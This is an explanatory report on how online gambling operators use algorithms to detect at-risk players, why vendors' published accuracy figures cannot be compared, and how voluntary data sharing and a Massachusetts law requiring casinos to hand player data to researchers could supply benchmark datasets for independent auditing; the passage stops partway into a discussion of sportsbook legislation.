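# Legal duties to share data as a source of independent, regularly updated datasets for auditing consumer-protection algorithms

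## What are consumer-protection algorithms, and why can outsiders not check them?

A consumer-protection algorithm is software that a company uses to detect or prevent harm to its customers. The best-developed example comes from online gambling. Licensed gambling companies, called operators, hold their customers' account records and run programs that search these records for people whom gambling is harming or may soon harm. Researchers call this player risk detection. An operator that finds such a customer can send a warning, set a limit or close the account without restricting other customers.

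Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*, put the share of adults with problem gambling at 1.4% worldwide and at about 16% among people who play online casino games or slots. They argue that nobody can currently tell how well systems for detecting at-risk gamblers work, because no common dataset exists on which to compare them. They think laws that oblige operators to share data are the most likely way to get such a dataset and keep it current. Several of them have ties to the industry, which the paper discloses. Chris Percy, for instance, consults on BetBuddy, a detection system that the gambling supplier Playtech sells. These ties are not an obvious reason to discount the paper, since its main complaint is about the marketing of companies like Playtech.

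*Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, a 2025 review by Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, counts at least eleven European countries with legal provisions or principles on a "duty of care", under which gambling operators must track customers' behaviour and step in when it looks harmful: Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Great Britain, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Germany requires algorithm-based systems. The Dutch regulator gives operators a list of signals to monitor, including more than six hours of gambling in a day and a bank balance too low to cover a transfer. The British and French regulators recommend categories of indicators. In Britain, the High Court has ruled that operators owe their customers no duty of care, whatever the licence conditions suggest. Spain has gone furthest, giving its regulator a legal mandate to build a single model that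 every licensed operator must use. Elsewhere operators usually choose their own method.

Many operators buy their system from a vendor. The Danish vendor Mindway AI says it reaches more than 15.9 million active players a month in over 73 jurisdictions.

### From account records to a warning

The raw material is account data: time-stamped records of a customer's bets, deposits, withdrawals, sessions and use of limits. An online operator collects all of this as a matter of course, whereas a casino floor yields such records only when a customer puts a loyalty card into the machine. Developers condense the records into behavioural markers, such as the number of deposits in a day or the net loss over a month. Ghaharian and colleagues sort the markers in the academic literature into five groups:

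- play, meaning the betting itself, including the size of bets and the losses;
- payment, meaning deposits and withdrawals;
- engagement, meaning when, how often and on how many products someone gambles;
- use of safety tools, such as deposit limits and breaks;
- profile, such as age and date of registration.

Some models use fewer than ten markers and others more than a hundred. According to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *AI and Player Risk Identification and Response Research Report* (2025), many recommended markers lacked evidence, and payment markers had the strongest evidence.

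To turn markers into a score, developers usually need examples of players whose condition they already know. The recorded outcome that the algorithm has to predict is called the label. One common label is a score on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a nine-question survey scored from 0 to 27. Researchers ask a sample of customers to fill it in and link the answers to their accounts. Another is self-exclusion, a customer's own request that the operator bar them from gambling for a period. Operators already hold that record, so they don't need to collect new data. Researchers dispute how well either label captures harm. The software searches for the combination of markers that best separates the labelled groups, and the operator then applies that combination to everyone else. The result is a number, or a band such as low, medium or high risk. Ten of the 31 academic studies in the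 review by Marionneau and colleagues did not use labels at this stage. Instead, the software grouped similar players, and the researchers then judged which groups looked harmful.

A score past some threshold triggers a response. Entain (2022), the group that owns Ladbrokes and Coral, lists the real-time triggers in its ARC system as unusual deposits, longer time on its sites, several types of payment, and declined deposits. The customer may then see a mid-session suggestion to set a deposit limit or take a break, as Fortune (2021) reported when Entain was piloting the system. Stronger responses include a call from staff and an exclusion that the customer did not ask for. Some systems also name the markers that drove the score, so that someone who keeps raising deposits gets a message about deposits, as a BetBuddy representative describes in Vixio's *Artificial Intelligence Set To Play Significant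 Role In Identifying Problem Gamblers*.

There are reasons to want outsiders to check these algorithms. Operators rarely know a customer's income, debts or state of mind, so two players whose records look identical can face very different risks. Operators also earn much of their revenue from heavy spenders, many of whom have gambling problems, so a system that works well costs them money. Marionneau and colleagues cite an evaluation of one set of markers among sports bettors in which fewer than 1% ever crossed a risk threshold, which looks low compared with estimates of online problem gambling. The thresholds may be too high, the markers may be poor, or those bettors may have been healthier than most. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing which bettors were really at risk.

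### Why "90% accurate" can mean nothing

In statistics, accuracy is the share of all players whom the algorithm classifies correctly. It is a bad measure when few players are at risk. If 100 of 1,000 players are at risk, a model that flags nobody is still 90% accurate, because it is right about the other 900.

Two other measures show the difference. Sensitivity is the share of truly at-risk players whom the algorithm flags. Precision is the share of flagged players who are truly at risk. Suppose a working model flags 160 of the 1,000 players, 80 of them correctly. It also correctly clears 820, so it is right about 900 players in all.

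| Model | Players flagged | At-risk players found | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 0% | none to measure |
| Working model | 160 | 80 of 100 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Flags everybody | 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The useless model and the working one have the same accuracy. The last row shows that sensitivity alone is no better a guide, because an operator can reach 100% by sending every customer a warning. Lowering a model's threshold finds more of the people at risk but also bothers more of the people who are not, some of whom will switch to a competitor. The public therefore learns very little when a company publishes only one of these numbers.

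### What the published claims measured

Ghaharian and colleagues collect three such numbers from the industry's own publicity: over 80% from Sustainable Interaction, 87% from Mindway AI and over 90% from Entain. The numbers may not be comparable, because the last two are not ordinary accuracy. If the 80% is ordinary accuracy, a model that flagged nobody would beat it in any population with 10% at risk, because it would be right about the other 90%.

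Mindway AI's *The secret to our award-winning software* describes its GameScanner product as detecting at least 87% of the cases "that a human expert would detect". This figure is a sensitivity that treats the judgement of Mindway's own panel of experts as the truth, and it leaves out false alarms. An outside test in 2020 by Gaming Laboratories International, a testing company for the gambling industry, reported in the trade publication InterGame, also left out false alarms. Of the players whom human assessors rated as potential problem gamblers, GameScanner put at least 88.5% in the same category, and at least 99% in either that category or the milder "at-risk" one. A program that rated every customer a potential problem gambler would have scored 100% on both measures.

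Entain's figure comes from EPIC Risk Management, a consultancy on gambling harm. A footnote in Entain's *Responsible moments* breaks it down into 96% for the top 50 high-risk players, 92% for a random sample of high-risk players and 80% for a random sample of medium-risk players. The model seems to have already rated these players high or medium risk. If so, the percentages show how often EPIC agreed with the rating, which is close to precision. The footnote lists no sample of players rated low-risk, so the audit could not have shown how many people in trouble the model had missed. EPIC is also hard to count as an independent evaluator, meaning someone who tests an algorithm but does not make it, use it or get paid directly by those who do. On an earlier page that gave the figure as over 80%, Entain thanks EPIC for advising it on how to approach customers who show signs of problem gambling.

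So the 87% and the 90% are answers to opposite questions, and readers could not use them to rank the products even if both companies had calculated them correctly. Three things would have to match before a comparison made sense.

An algorithm's measured performance depends partly on how risk is defined. GameScanner's result rises from 88.5% to 99% when the milder category counts as a hit, with no change to the software. A rival that defined risk as self-exclusion or a score of 5 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) would target a different set of people.

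A model's precision, the share of its flags that are right, also depends on prevalence, the share of players in the sample who really are at risk. Marionneau and colleagues give the example of 1,000 players, ten of whom have gambling problems. A model finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 100 of the other 990, so only nine of its 109 flags are right, a precision of about 8%. If 100 of the 1,000 players had problems, a model with the same error rates would find 90 of them and wrongly flag about 91 others, a precision of roughly half.

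Results also depend on how a model is tested. A model can fit the quirks of the players whose records were used to build it, and it will then do worse on other players. The choice of sample matters too. Entain's own figures are 96% for the most extreme 50 players and 80% for medium-risk ones. Companies also decide for themselves whether to publish, and Ghaharian and colleagues note that the rest of the industry's silence could reflect privacy concerns or poor results.

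In its 2022 statement, Entain also reported that 41% of medium- and high-risk customers moved to low or no risk after an intervention. It did not compare them with similar customers who received no message. People who gamble unusually heavily one month may well gamble less the next anyway, and Entain appears to have used its own model to determine who had moved.

### Checking the paperwork, the code or the results

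An outsider could check a detection system by reading the operator's documents about it, inspecting its code, or running the system on data and counting the mistakes. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which British regulators work together, makes a similar distinction between governance, technical and empirical audits. Regulators mostly read documents, and Sweden is an example of how much they can learn this way.

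Swedish law requires gambling operators to monitor customers for harmful play and help them cut down. In February 2020, the Swedish Gambling Authority told every licensed operator to submit an action plan within a month. *What do they say they are doing?* (Lakew and Lindner, 2025) scored 52 of these plans, obtained through a freedom of information request, on eight themes from 0 (missing) to 4 (excellent). The plans ran from half a page to 47 pages, and the median overall score was a little under 2.

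Risk identification scored highest of the eight themes, with a mean of 2.67, and 18 of the 52 plans got full marks on it. Fifteen operators described a proprietary in-house system, and others named general-purpose tools such as the charting program Tableau. Plans with middling and low scores were vaguer, defining risk inconsistently and offering statements of principle instead of methods. Lakew and Lindner thought some plans read more like summaries of the research literature than working documents, and several described at length systems that the operator intended to introduce. The plans are more than six years old and date from the first phase of a new licensing regime, so current ones may be better.

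Even a perfect score would not show that a system works. Lakew and Lindner acknowledge that they graded written plans, and they did not see what operators did with real customers. A plan can describe its markers, thresholds and escalation steps in full while the model behind it misses half the people it should find. Regulators tend to learn of such misses one at a time, after the event. Ghaharian and colleagues, for example, cite a fine of about £0.7 million that the British regulator imposed on Corbett Bookmakers in March 2025, partly because the firm had failed to identify a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days as possibly at risk.

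Inspecting the code would reveal more, but operators and vendors treat it as commercial property. Marionneau and colleagues tried to assess eleven commercial and in-house systems but could not compare them systematically because the public descriptions contained little beyond generalities and promotion. Only one company provided even sample code. *Detection of harms*, advice to the British Gambling Commission hosted on its website, recommends requiring operators to publish their procedures for detecting harmful play. Publication would show which markers a system uses and whether its thresholds look absurd, but not how many at-risk players it misses, because that depends on the players as well as the code. The more complex models are also hard for their own makers to interpret.

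The remaining option is to run the system on data. For a social media platform, outsiders can do part of this with data they gather themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists six methods for regulators who inspect platforms, including scraping public pages, surveying users and using "sock puppets", fake accounts that auditors control. Most of these methods do not work for gambling. Account data is private, so auditors cannot scrape it. A fake gambler could show whether a burst of deposits triggers a warning, but is not actually in trouble, so cannot help measure sensitivity or precision. To measure those, an evaluator needs labelled records of real players and must run every competing system on the same records.

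A benchmark dataset is a fixed, documented dataset with defined tasks and measures on which people can compare algorithms. The standard early example in machine learning is MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each labelled with the correct answer. Before MNIST, digit-recognition researchers tested their programs on incompatible collections and could not tell whose was better. Player risk detection still has this problem. Ajhari, Aji and colleagues (2026), in *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, reviewed 39 computer-science studies, including fifteen on detecting gambling websites and nine on detecting harm to gamblers. Twenty-seven of the 39 had released no data or code, and differences in datasets and protocols ruled out any direct comparison of performance. Of the 31 studies that Marionneau and colleagues reviewed, only four had opened their data to others. Many of the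 remaining researchers could not share their data because the gambling company that supplied the records had not given permission.

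## What player data have researchers obtained without a legal duty?

Where no law requires operators to share account data, researchers usually get it by persuading a single company. A few have asked gamblers for their data instead, and in Britain the regulator has helped researchers approach several operators at once. Some of the resulting datasets are public, but those are old, are small or lack the bets themselves.

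### Records that companies released

The closest thing to a public benchmark is a set of account records from bwin, a European sports-betting site. The Division on Addiction, a research group at a Harvard teaching hospital, obtained the records and published them through its Transparency Project, a public archive of addiction data. Some of the accounts have a rough label, because bwin recorded why customers closed them and one possible reason was "gambling problems".

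*Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* (Delfabbro, Parke and Catania, 2023) reviewed 58 publications that used operators' records, and several of them used bwin's. One describes 40,499 sports bettors. Another examined the early betting of 530 people who had closed their accounts, and a second team reanalysed the same 530, which is rare in gambling research. Ghaharian and colleagues call the bwin dataset a de facto benchmark. By 2013 one researcher had used it to compare several machine-learning methods on the same players.

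bwin's records also let researchers test a rule that operators had written. Five large operators, including William Hill and the company that is now Entain, had worked out nine markers of harm, such as failed deposits and late-night gambling. Each marker scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more out of 27 calls for some kind of intervention. As Auer and Griffiths (2022) recount in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, McAuliffe and colleagues applied the rule to bwin bettors from 2005–2007 and 2015–2017. Very few of them scored high enough on an average day to trigger an intervention, and high scores went with very heavy betting, so the rule may add little to a simple count of money staked.

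All of these records cover one company's customers. The newer ones are now nine years old, and the older ones predate smartphone betting.

Industry donors later gave payments data to the Payments Research Collaborative at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV), which in 2023 published a peer-reviewed description of transactions by online casino players and sports bettors. The group put subsets of the data in a public repository for anyone to use. In a 2024 study, several of the same researchers found that risk profiles based on payments at one gambling brand carried over poorly to others. This matters to any operator that buys a system developed on another company's customers.

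Public payment records are useful, but they show only deposits and withdrawals. An algorithm that uses stakes, losses or session length needs data on the play in between.

### Records that customers released

Gamblers can also supply data themselves through their banks, without operators having a say. For *The relationship between gambling behaviour and gambling-related harm*, Zendle and Newall (2024) used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 424 British people who had gambled in the past year. The participants filled in the PGSI and agreed to share their bank records through open banking, a system that lets customers give third parties access to their accounts.

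The British government had proposed checking whether gamblers could afford their losses once those losses reached £125 a month. Zendle and Newall found that, after subtracting withdrawals, gamblers with no sign of harm spent an average of £16.41 a month, while those who scored 5 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index spent £208.91. They concluded that the checks would rarely affect people who were not being harmed by gambling.

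According to Ghaharian and colleagues, Zendle and Newall also released a synthetic version of the dataset, made up of artificial records that copy the statistical patterns of the real ones. This is meant to protect the people behind the real records, and it lets other researchers work with the synthetic data freely.

Unlike an operator's own data, bank records show a person's income and their payments to every gambling company they use. But they don't show individual bets or sessions, so nobody could run a typical operator's algorithm on them. The sample is also small. Only a modest number of the 424 people can have serious gambling problems, and people who sign up for paid studies and agree to share their bank statements may not resemble gamblers in general.

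### Patterns of Play

The Patterns of Play study was the most ambitious British attempt to get data from operators without compelling them. The Gambling Commission commissioned it with the charity GambleAware, and seven operators agreed to take part. NatCen Social Research, a non-profit institute, ran it with Professors David Forrest and Ian McHale of the University of Liverpool.

Forrest and McHale (2022) explain in *Patterns of Play Technical Report 2* that the team first held a half-day workshop with the operators to find out what data they could feasibly provide. Each operator then listed all its British accounts that had been active between July 2018 and June 2019, and the researchers themselves chose 20,000 accounts from each list. They deliberately oversampled frequent gamblers, who are few but account for most of the spending, and later corrected for this with statistical weights.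 The final sample had 139,152 accounts and represented 10.23 million.

The records listed the time, stake and payout of every bet, except for slots and casino games. For those they gave totals for each 15 minutes, because a slots player can spin dozens of times a minute. The researchers also asked for data on deposits, withdrawals, use of safety tools, messages and calls from the operator, and the width of the customer's screen, from which they could guess the type of device.

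Some of the data the researchers requested was unavailable or of poor quality. Gender was missing for 14.1% of the accounts, and some operators had not kept the odds on losing bets. The records of GAMSTOP, the national scheme through which people exclude themselves from all licensed gambling sites, were too inconsistent to use. Operators also withheld customers' postcodes to protect privacy, so NatCen sent them a table that converted each postcode into a measure of how deprived the area was. Most of these gaps look more like poor record-keeping or ordinary caution than obstruction.

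The choice of operators was a bigger problem, because the sample covered less of online gaming than of online betting, and problem gambling was more common in gaming. The seven companies took 85.5% of what British customers spent on online betting, but only 37.5% of what they spent on online gaming, which covers slots, casino games, bingo and poker. Survey data from around the same time showed problem gambling among 8.5% of people who played online slots, casino games or bingo, and 3.7% of people who bet with online bookmakers.

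The project also struggled to get labels. Forrest, McHale and colleagues (2022) report in *Patterns of Play Extended Executive Summary Report* that only two of the seven operators agreed to a follow-up survey that included the PGSI. Those two emailed 16,935 customers, and the team linked 1,806 accounts to survey answers. The September 2021 survey asked about the previous year, but the account data stopped in June 2019. The researchers could show that heavy spending predicted problems two to three years later, but they had no PGSI scores from the period the betting records covered.

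An earlier project obtained more than five times as many labelled accounts as Patterns of Play. The consultancy PwC (2017) sent a survey to over 160,000 customers of four large British operators for GambleAware and collected account data for the roughly 10,000 who responded.

Patterns of Play was also slow. Forrest and McHale (2021) published the first findings, *Exploring Online Patterns of Play*, in March 2021, about twenty months after the period the data covered had ended. The operators must have delivered their records in that time. The full reports came out in June 2022, when the records were three to four years old.

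### A rough check on the operators' systems

Even so, the data let outsiders check the operators in a way that the operators' own publicity does not. Over the year, the seven operators contacted 3.9% of their customers out of concern about their gambling, mostly by email. The Health Survey for England suggested that about 10% of online gamblers were at moderate risk or worse. If that was also true of these customers, and if every contact went to someone at risk, the operators would have reached 39% of the customers they should have contacted. The real share must have been lower, because some contacts will have gone to people without a problem.

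This is a crude estimate of sensitivity. Operators may have contacted some at-risk customers before the year began, and people who spread their gambling over several companies can look low-risk to each one. Forrest and McHale thought these explanations unlikely to account for the whole gap. They also found that 64.5% of customers who had lost more than £2,000 in the year received no contact, and fewer than 1% received a phone call. They recommended that operators lower their thresholds.

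Customers who did get a call gambled much less in the following month. Forrest and McHale caution that they had no comparison group, which is also a weakness of Entain's 41% figure, and that some customers may have moved to another site.

The researchers asked for a record of contacts with customers but not for the risk scores behind them. It is therefore unclear from the data whether the algorithm missed most of the heavy losers or flagged them all and staff did nothing. An auditor would want to know which happened, because a flawed algorithm calls for better software, while a failure to act on its warnings calls for a fine.

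Ghaharian and colleagues report that barriers limited other researchers' access to the data, but they do not name the barriers. One plausible explanation is that the operators had agreed to a single project. The specification they received listed its research questions and matched each type of data to them, so a team with other questions would probably have needed to negotiate again.

### The usual arrangement

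Most studies involve one operator and one team. Auer and Griffiths, for example, obtained records of 1,287 players from an unnamed European online casino. The players had filled in the PGSI on the casino's website between September 2021 and February 2022. The records covered every bet, win, deposit and withdrawal, with the account balance before and after each one. They trained two kinds of machine-learning model on these records and found that problem gamblers lost more per session, deposited more often within a session and more often emptied their accounts.

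This dataset has nearly everything an evaluator could want for one casino. But an outsider who wanted to repeat the analysis or test another model on the same players would not know which company to ask for the data. The sample is also unusual because it consists of people who went to the responsible-gambling page on their own initiative and took the questionnaire without a prompt from the casino.

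Delfabbro and colleagues also found that many of the papers they reviewed come from the same operator and the same researchers, and that most of the data are European. Auer, who works for neccton, an Austrian company that sells player-tracking software, is the lead author of 14 of the 58 publications. Catania, who co-wrote the review, works for the operator Kindred. None of this makes the research wrong, but it does suggest that researchers who get access tend to have connections to the industry.

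For *Fair Game* (2013), Cassidy, Loussouarn and Pisac interviewed 109 researchers, policymakers and people in the gambling industry in Europe, Australia, North America, Hong Kong and Macau. They concluded that operators refused or ignored most requests for data and alone decided what was commercially sensitive. One executive described telling researchers to keep in touch and "maybe we can sort something out next year". Access often depended on a chance meeting or a long friendship with a manager, and could be lost when that manager left. One researcher claimed to be the only person in the world with a particular dataset.

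Some interviewees, however, reported no interference, and several praised state lotteries. Economists said they had less trouble than psychologists, partly because they study typical gamblers and rarely recommend restrictions. That is worrying for auditing, since an auditor's job is to look for failures.

*Dark patterns in online gambling* (McGarrigle, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 publications on website designs that steer gamblers against their own interests. Only one was a field trial with real customers, and most of the others relied on surveys, commentary or researchers posing as customers. The review attributes the lack of evidence on how these designs change behaviour to restricted access to operators' data, and recommends requiring operators to work with researchers.

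### What goodwill can and cannot supply

The best argument for voluntary sharing is that a willing operator would explain its data fields, fix errors and help create labels better than a reluctant one. Patterns of Play obtained PGSI scores because two operators emailed their own customers. A law that only required copies of existing records would not have produced those scores. A mandate could also require operators to send surveys, but it would be harder to make them do so with enthusiasm.

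Voluntary deals can also be quick. Auer and Griffiths published in July 2022, five months after their last player answered the questionnaire. Patterns of Play took far longer, but it involved seven companies and a survey during a pandemic. Dealing with one operator seems to be faster, but it also makes the results hard to generalise.

Without a legal duty, an operator can refuse at any stage. Five of the seven operators in Patterns of Play did not take part in its survey, which would have shown most directly which players were in trouble. An operator that suspects its detection system is poor has the strongest reason to refuse, so a benchmark that relied on volunteers would probably make the industry look better than it is. An operator that has shared data once also doesn't have to do so again. The two sets of bwin records that McAuliffe and colleagues used are about ten years apart, and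 Patterns of Play covers a single year.

Ghaharian and colleagues mention two recent voluntary schemes in which gambling operators share data with each other, but not with independent evaluators. The Responsible Online Gaming Association, an American industry body, has announced a clearing house through which its members will share data on customers who exclude themselves from gambling. In Britain, the Betting and Gaming Council, a trade association, supports GamProtect, through which participating operators can share information. Both schemes could help to stop a vulnerable customer from moving to the next site. They also weaken a common excuse for refusing researchers access, because if competitors can find a lawful and secure way to exchange sensitive customer records, it is harder to argue that an approved researcher could never see them.

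## How did Massachusetts turn a legal duty into a research dataset?

Section 97 of the 2011 law that legalised casinos in Massachusetts requires them to give their customer tracking data to the state regulator, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, for researchers to use. The Public Health Advocacy Institute (2024), a legal research centre at Northeastern University that later sued the commission over section 97, called this requirement the first commitment of its kind in the country. Researchers could not apply for any of the data until 10 July 2026, more than fourteen years after the law passed.

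### What section 97 requires

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Establishing Expanded Gaming in the Commonwealth* requires every "gaming establishment" to supply tracking data from its loyalty programmes, player cards, tracking software, online gambling transactions or any other information system. It defines a gaming establishment as premises approved under a casino licence. Section 97 overrides any state law to the contrary, so a casino cannot withhold the records by citing a state confidentiality rule.

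The commission must then hire an experienced nonprofit research body to build a system that automatically removes some fields and keeps others.

| | Removed | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player | name, street address, bank or credit details, last four digits of the zip code | gender, age, region of residence |
| Play | nothing listed | frequency, length and speed of play, denomination, amounts wagered, number of lines or hands |
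| Game | name, manufacturer | reel configuration, return to player, volatility, denomination |

Return to player is the share of stakes that a game pays back over the long run. Volatility is how unevenly it pays out, so a very volatile slot machine pays rarely but in large amounts. The commission can keep fields beyond those in the table because the legislature wrote that the information it keeps is "not limited to" those fields.

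The drafters presumably meant the zip-code clause to apply to nine-digit codes, known as ZIP+4, where removing the last four digits leaves the ordinary five. Read literally, the clause would also cut a five-digit code to its first digit. That digit is 0 throughout Massachusetts, the rest of New England and New Jersey, so the commission would lose the "region of residence" it has to keep.

Removing game names protects the manufacturers' intellectual property but somewhat limits research. Mark Gottlieb, who runs the Public Health Advocacy Institute, said in NEPM's *Public health leaders drop 'data' lawsuit against MA gambling commission* (2026) that the data might show that people play a particular slot machine in a harmful way, and that the state could then order changes to its features. Researchers will be able to connect harmful play with features such as high volatility, but they won't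 be able to identify the machine unless its combination of features reveals which one it is. This loss matters less for detecting player risk, since most markers describe what the player does.

The commission passes the anonymised records to a "research facility", which must make them available to "qualified researchers" for three purposes:

- analysing how gambling addiction develops and progresses;
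- developing evidence-based strategies to minimise harm;
- developing evidence-based systems to monitor, detect and intervene in high-risk gambling.

The last purpose is close to what Ghaharian and colleagues asked for fourteen years later. However, it covers developing a system, and an independent evaluator usually wants to test one that somebody else has developed. A generous reading would include testing, because nobody can show that a system is evidence-based without testing it. The commission may also start its own studies, but that clause concerns measures that "the commonwealth has implemented", so it does not obviously cover an algorithm that a casino has bought or built.

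### Why it took until 2026

In 2014, before any casino had opened, the commission voted to postpone the project until all of them were operating. According to Vixio's *Massachusetts Regulator Hit With Lawsuit Over Delays In Player Data Collection* (2024), it did so because it feared putting some casinos at a competitive disadvantage. Plainridge Park opened in 2015, MGM Springfield in 2018 and Encore Boston Harbor in 2019.

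The fear had some basis, because with only one casino open, any finding from the state's casino data would have been about Plainridge Park's customers. But the commission could have collected the records from the start and withheld them until the other casinos opened, which would have preserved about four years of data.

The pandemic then caused further delays. CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news site, reported that staff had done some groundwork after Plainridge Park opened but that work picked up in earnest only in mid-2023. When commissioners discussed the project in public on 26 September 2024, they called the progress "miraculous". By then, none of the 2014 commissioners were still on the commission.

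The day before that meeting, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission had published a request for information, a formal way to ask possible suppliers what they could offer. It asked about existing software that could anonymise records on the casino's premises, transmit them securely and link them across operators (*MGC posts Request for Information for Casino Player Data Anonymization and Linkage*). Respondents had to be nonprofit or government bodies, or able to partner with one. They also needed servers in the United States and experience of doing this work with gambling regulators and operators.

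Section 97 does not require records to be linked, but the commission asked for linkage, which makes the dataset much more useful because it can reveal players who spread their losses over several casinos. The matching has to be prepared before names are removed, because the records can't be matched afterwards. In one common method, every casino runs the same program, which turns a customer's identifying details into the same code at each casino.

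The Public Health Advocacy Institute sued in Massachusetts Superior Court at the end of October 2024, seeking a mandamus order, which compels a public body to carry out a mandatory legal duty. The institute complained that the commission had yet to collect "a single piece of data" from any casino.

*Lawsuit Secures Researcher Access To MA Casino Data* (Pempus, 2026) reports what followed, based on the account of the institute that brought the suit. In 2025 the commission signed a contract with the University of Massachusetts to store and anonymise the data, and began collecting records from the casinos. The university's Donahue Institute built a portal through which researchers can apply, and the commission opened it on 10 July 2026. On 23 July the plaintiff announced that it had joined the commission in asking the court to dismiss the suit.

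### Who was to blame for the delay?

The commission's chair, Jordan Maynard, argued in September 2024 that the legislature had deliberately set no deadline because it understood that casinos would take time to open. Mark Vander Linden, the commission's research director, said that the 2014 vote had not stopped his staff from designing a framework for collecting and storing the data, developing a data dictionary (which defines every field), refining a data-use agreement and writing privacy policies. When the suit ended, a spokesperson told NEPM that the work had begun in 2016, long before the suit.

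The advocates replied that the duty was unambiguous and had applied since the commission's creation. All three casinos had been open for five years by the time of the suit. Gottlieb said the commission had moved only after "two years of nudging". He thought the project would have gone much faster if the state had made a usable data format a condition of a casino licence. Meanwhile, three companies had opened casinos with their own record-keeping systems.

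Maynard is right that section 97 has no date. The same act sets dates for other tasks, including a report on charitable gaming by 1 April 2012 and one on horse race betting by 1 January 2013. The legislators could have set a deadline here too but did not, perhaps for the reason Maynard gives. His argument excuses waiting until 2019, when the last casino opened, but the portal opened seven years after that.

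The commission can account for most of those seven years if the pandemic delayed it by nearly three and the building work took another three. The pandemic delay was probably longer than necessary. In June 2020, a few months into the pandemic, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission (2020) launched an online platform for sharing its other research datasets. A casino had also supplied player data during the seven years, when Plainridge Park and its supplier Scientific Games prepared records for the *PlayMyWay Preliminary Evaluation* (2017), a commission-funded study of a tool with which slot players set themselves a budget. A single extract from one casino is easier to produce than a continuing supply of linkable data from three, but a similar extract would have been a start.

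It is hard to tell how much the suit achieved. Its lawyers said it had accomplished its entire purpose, but the request for information came out a month before they filed, and at that point Vander Linden already expected to announce a partner by December 2024. However, the institute says it had been pressing the commission for two years by then, so its pressure began before the work picked up in 2023. Most likely, outside pressure helped restart the project and the suit made another long pause harder.

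The obstacle in Massachusetts was the regulator, which for years did not ask the casinos for their data. None of these accounts attributes the delay to casinos refusing to hand data over, as operators did in the voluntary projects. The legal duty did not prevent the delay, but it gave outsiders a remedy. The Public Health Advocacy Institute could take the commission to court under a specific paragraph of law, whereas nobody could have sued the five operators that stayed out of the Patterns of Play survey.

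### Applying for the data

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission now offers casino player data alongside the survey and economic datasets it already shared. The introduction to the Commission's *Casino Player Data Application* repeats the three purposes from section 97 and refers applicants to a brief version of the data dictionary. It mentions no fee. Neither the introduction nor section 97 explains who counts as a qualified researcher.

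The portal's usefulness for auditing will depend on that definition. A university team would presumably qualify. A company such as Mindway AI is a harder case. It could truthfully claim to be developing a system to detect high-risk gambling, but its commercial interest is why others want to check its work. If the facility admits vendors, it will have to decide whether they may tune their products on the records that evaluators would later use to test them.

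The older datasets have looser conditions. In its *Social and Economic Datasets Application*, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asks only that researchers share their findings with the commission and as widely as they can. The stricter limits on player records make sense because those records track individuals' behaviour in much more detail.

The commission has not published a separate cost for running the scheme. In *Fiscal Year 2027 (FY27) Budget Recommendations*, Serpa, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026) asked for an extra $997,400 for research, to implement section 97 and fund work on AI, suicide, young adults and local communities. The commissioners approved the budget 5–0 on 1 July 2026, according to minutes in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2026). The money comes from a state public health fund.

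By early December 2026, neither the commission nor any research team appeared to have announced an approved project. Until one of them does, outsiders can't judge how complete the records are, how far back they go, or how long an application takes.

### What an evaluator would still lack

Section 97 sets no deadline and does not require casinos to supply data more than once, so a casino that handed over a single batch could argue that it had complied. Regular updates therefore depend on what the commission demands and on whether future commissioners care about the project as much as the current ones say they do.

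Section 97 also gives researchers no clear right to the casinos' own risk scores. The duty covers customer tracking data "collected or generated by" tracking software or any other information system, which arguably includes risk scores that software generates about customers. But the list of information to keep does not include scores, warnings or calls from staff, and a casino could reasonably answer that the legislature had records of play in mind. The commission could try to settle the matter through its data dictionary.

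Without the scores, an evaluator could run published models on the records, as well as any commercial model whose owner agreed to share it, but could not find out whom a casino's system had flagged. Patterns of Play had the same limitation.

The list in section 97 has no labels either. The records will show how much someone staked and how fast, but not whether that person was in trouble with gambling. Massachusetts runs a statewide self-exclusion scheme, so the commission could have exclusions matched to the playing records before the names are removed. The open-ended wording of section 97 seems to allow this, and the match would give researchers a rough label without a new survey.

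The biggest gap is sports betting, which the state legalised in August 2022 under a different chapter of its laws. Section 97 covers only casinos, so it gives researchers no sportsbook records. Pempus quotes industry figures for 2025 in which Massachusetts casinos won $2.06 billion from players and sportsbooks won $865.2 million, about 30% of the combined total. Sportsbooks also hold more complete records than casinos, which can track only customers who use a card.

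The commission is interested in the sportsbooks' algorithms. In November 2025 Kasra Ghaharian, who led the paper on benchmarks, presented the commission's report on AI and player risk, according to the agenda in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Materials* (2025). *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after a *New York Times* investigation of the sportsbook DraftKings, the commission told its staff to question the company and to survey licensed sportsbooks on their use of AI. A survey collects the companies' own descriptions, and section 97 supplies no betting records that the commission or anyone else could use to check them.

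### Extending the duty to sportsbooks

Legislators have tried at least twice to close this gap. In 2024 a state representative from North Attleborough proposed an amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Aligning Sports Wagering Oversight with Gaming Oversight to Understand Gambling Habits*, that would have copied section 97 almost word for word into the sports-betting law, including references to reel configuration and numbers of lines, which don't apply to sports bets. The amendment improved on section 97 by correcting the zip-code clause to ZIP+4 and giving the commission until 31 March 2025 to sign a contract with a research body. It also required the commission to make a "good faith effort" to adopt the harm-reduction strategies and detection systems that came out of the research, whereas section 97 only requires it to ask for reports. The amendment evidently failed, because sportsbooks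 still had no such duty in July 2026.

Senator Keenan's Bettor Health Act, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.302*, is better suited to online betting.
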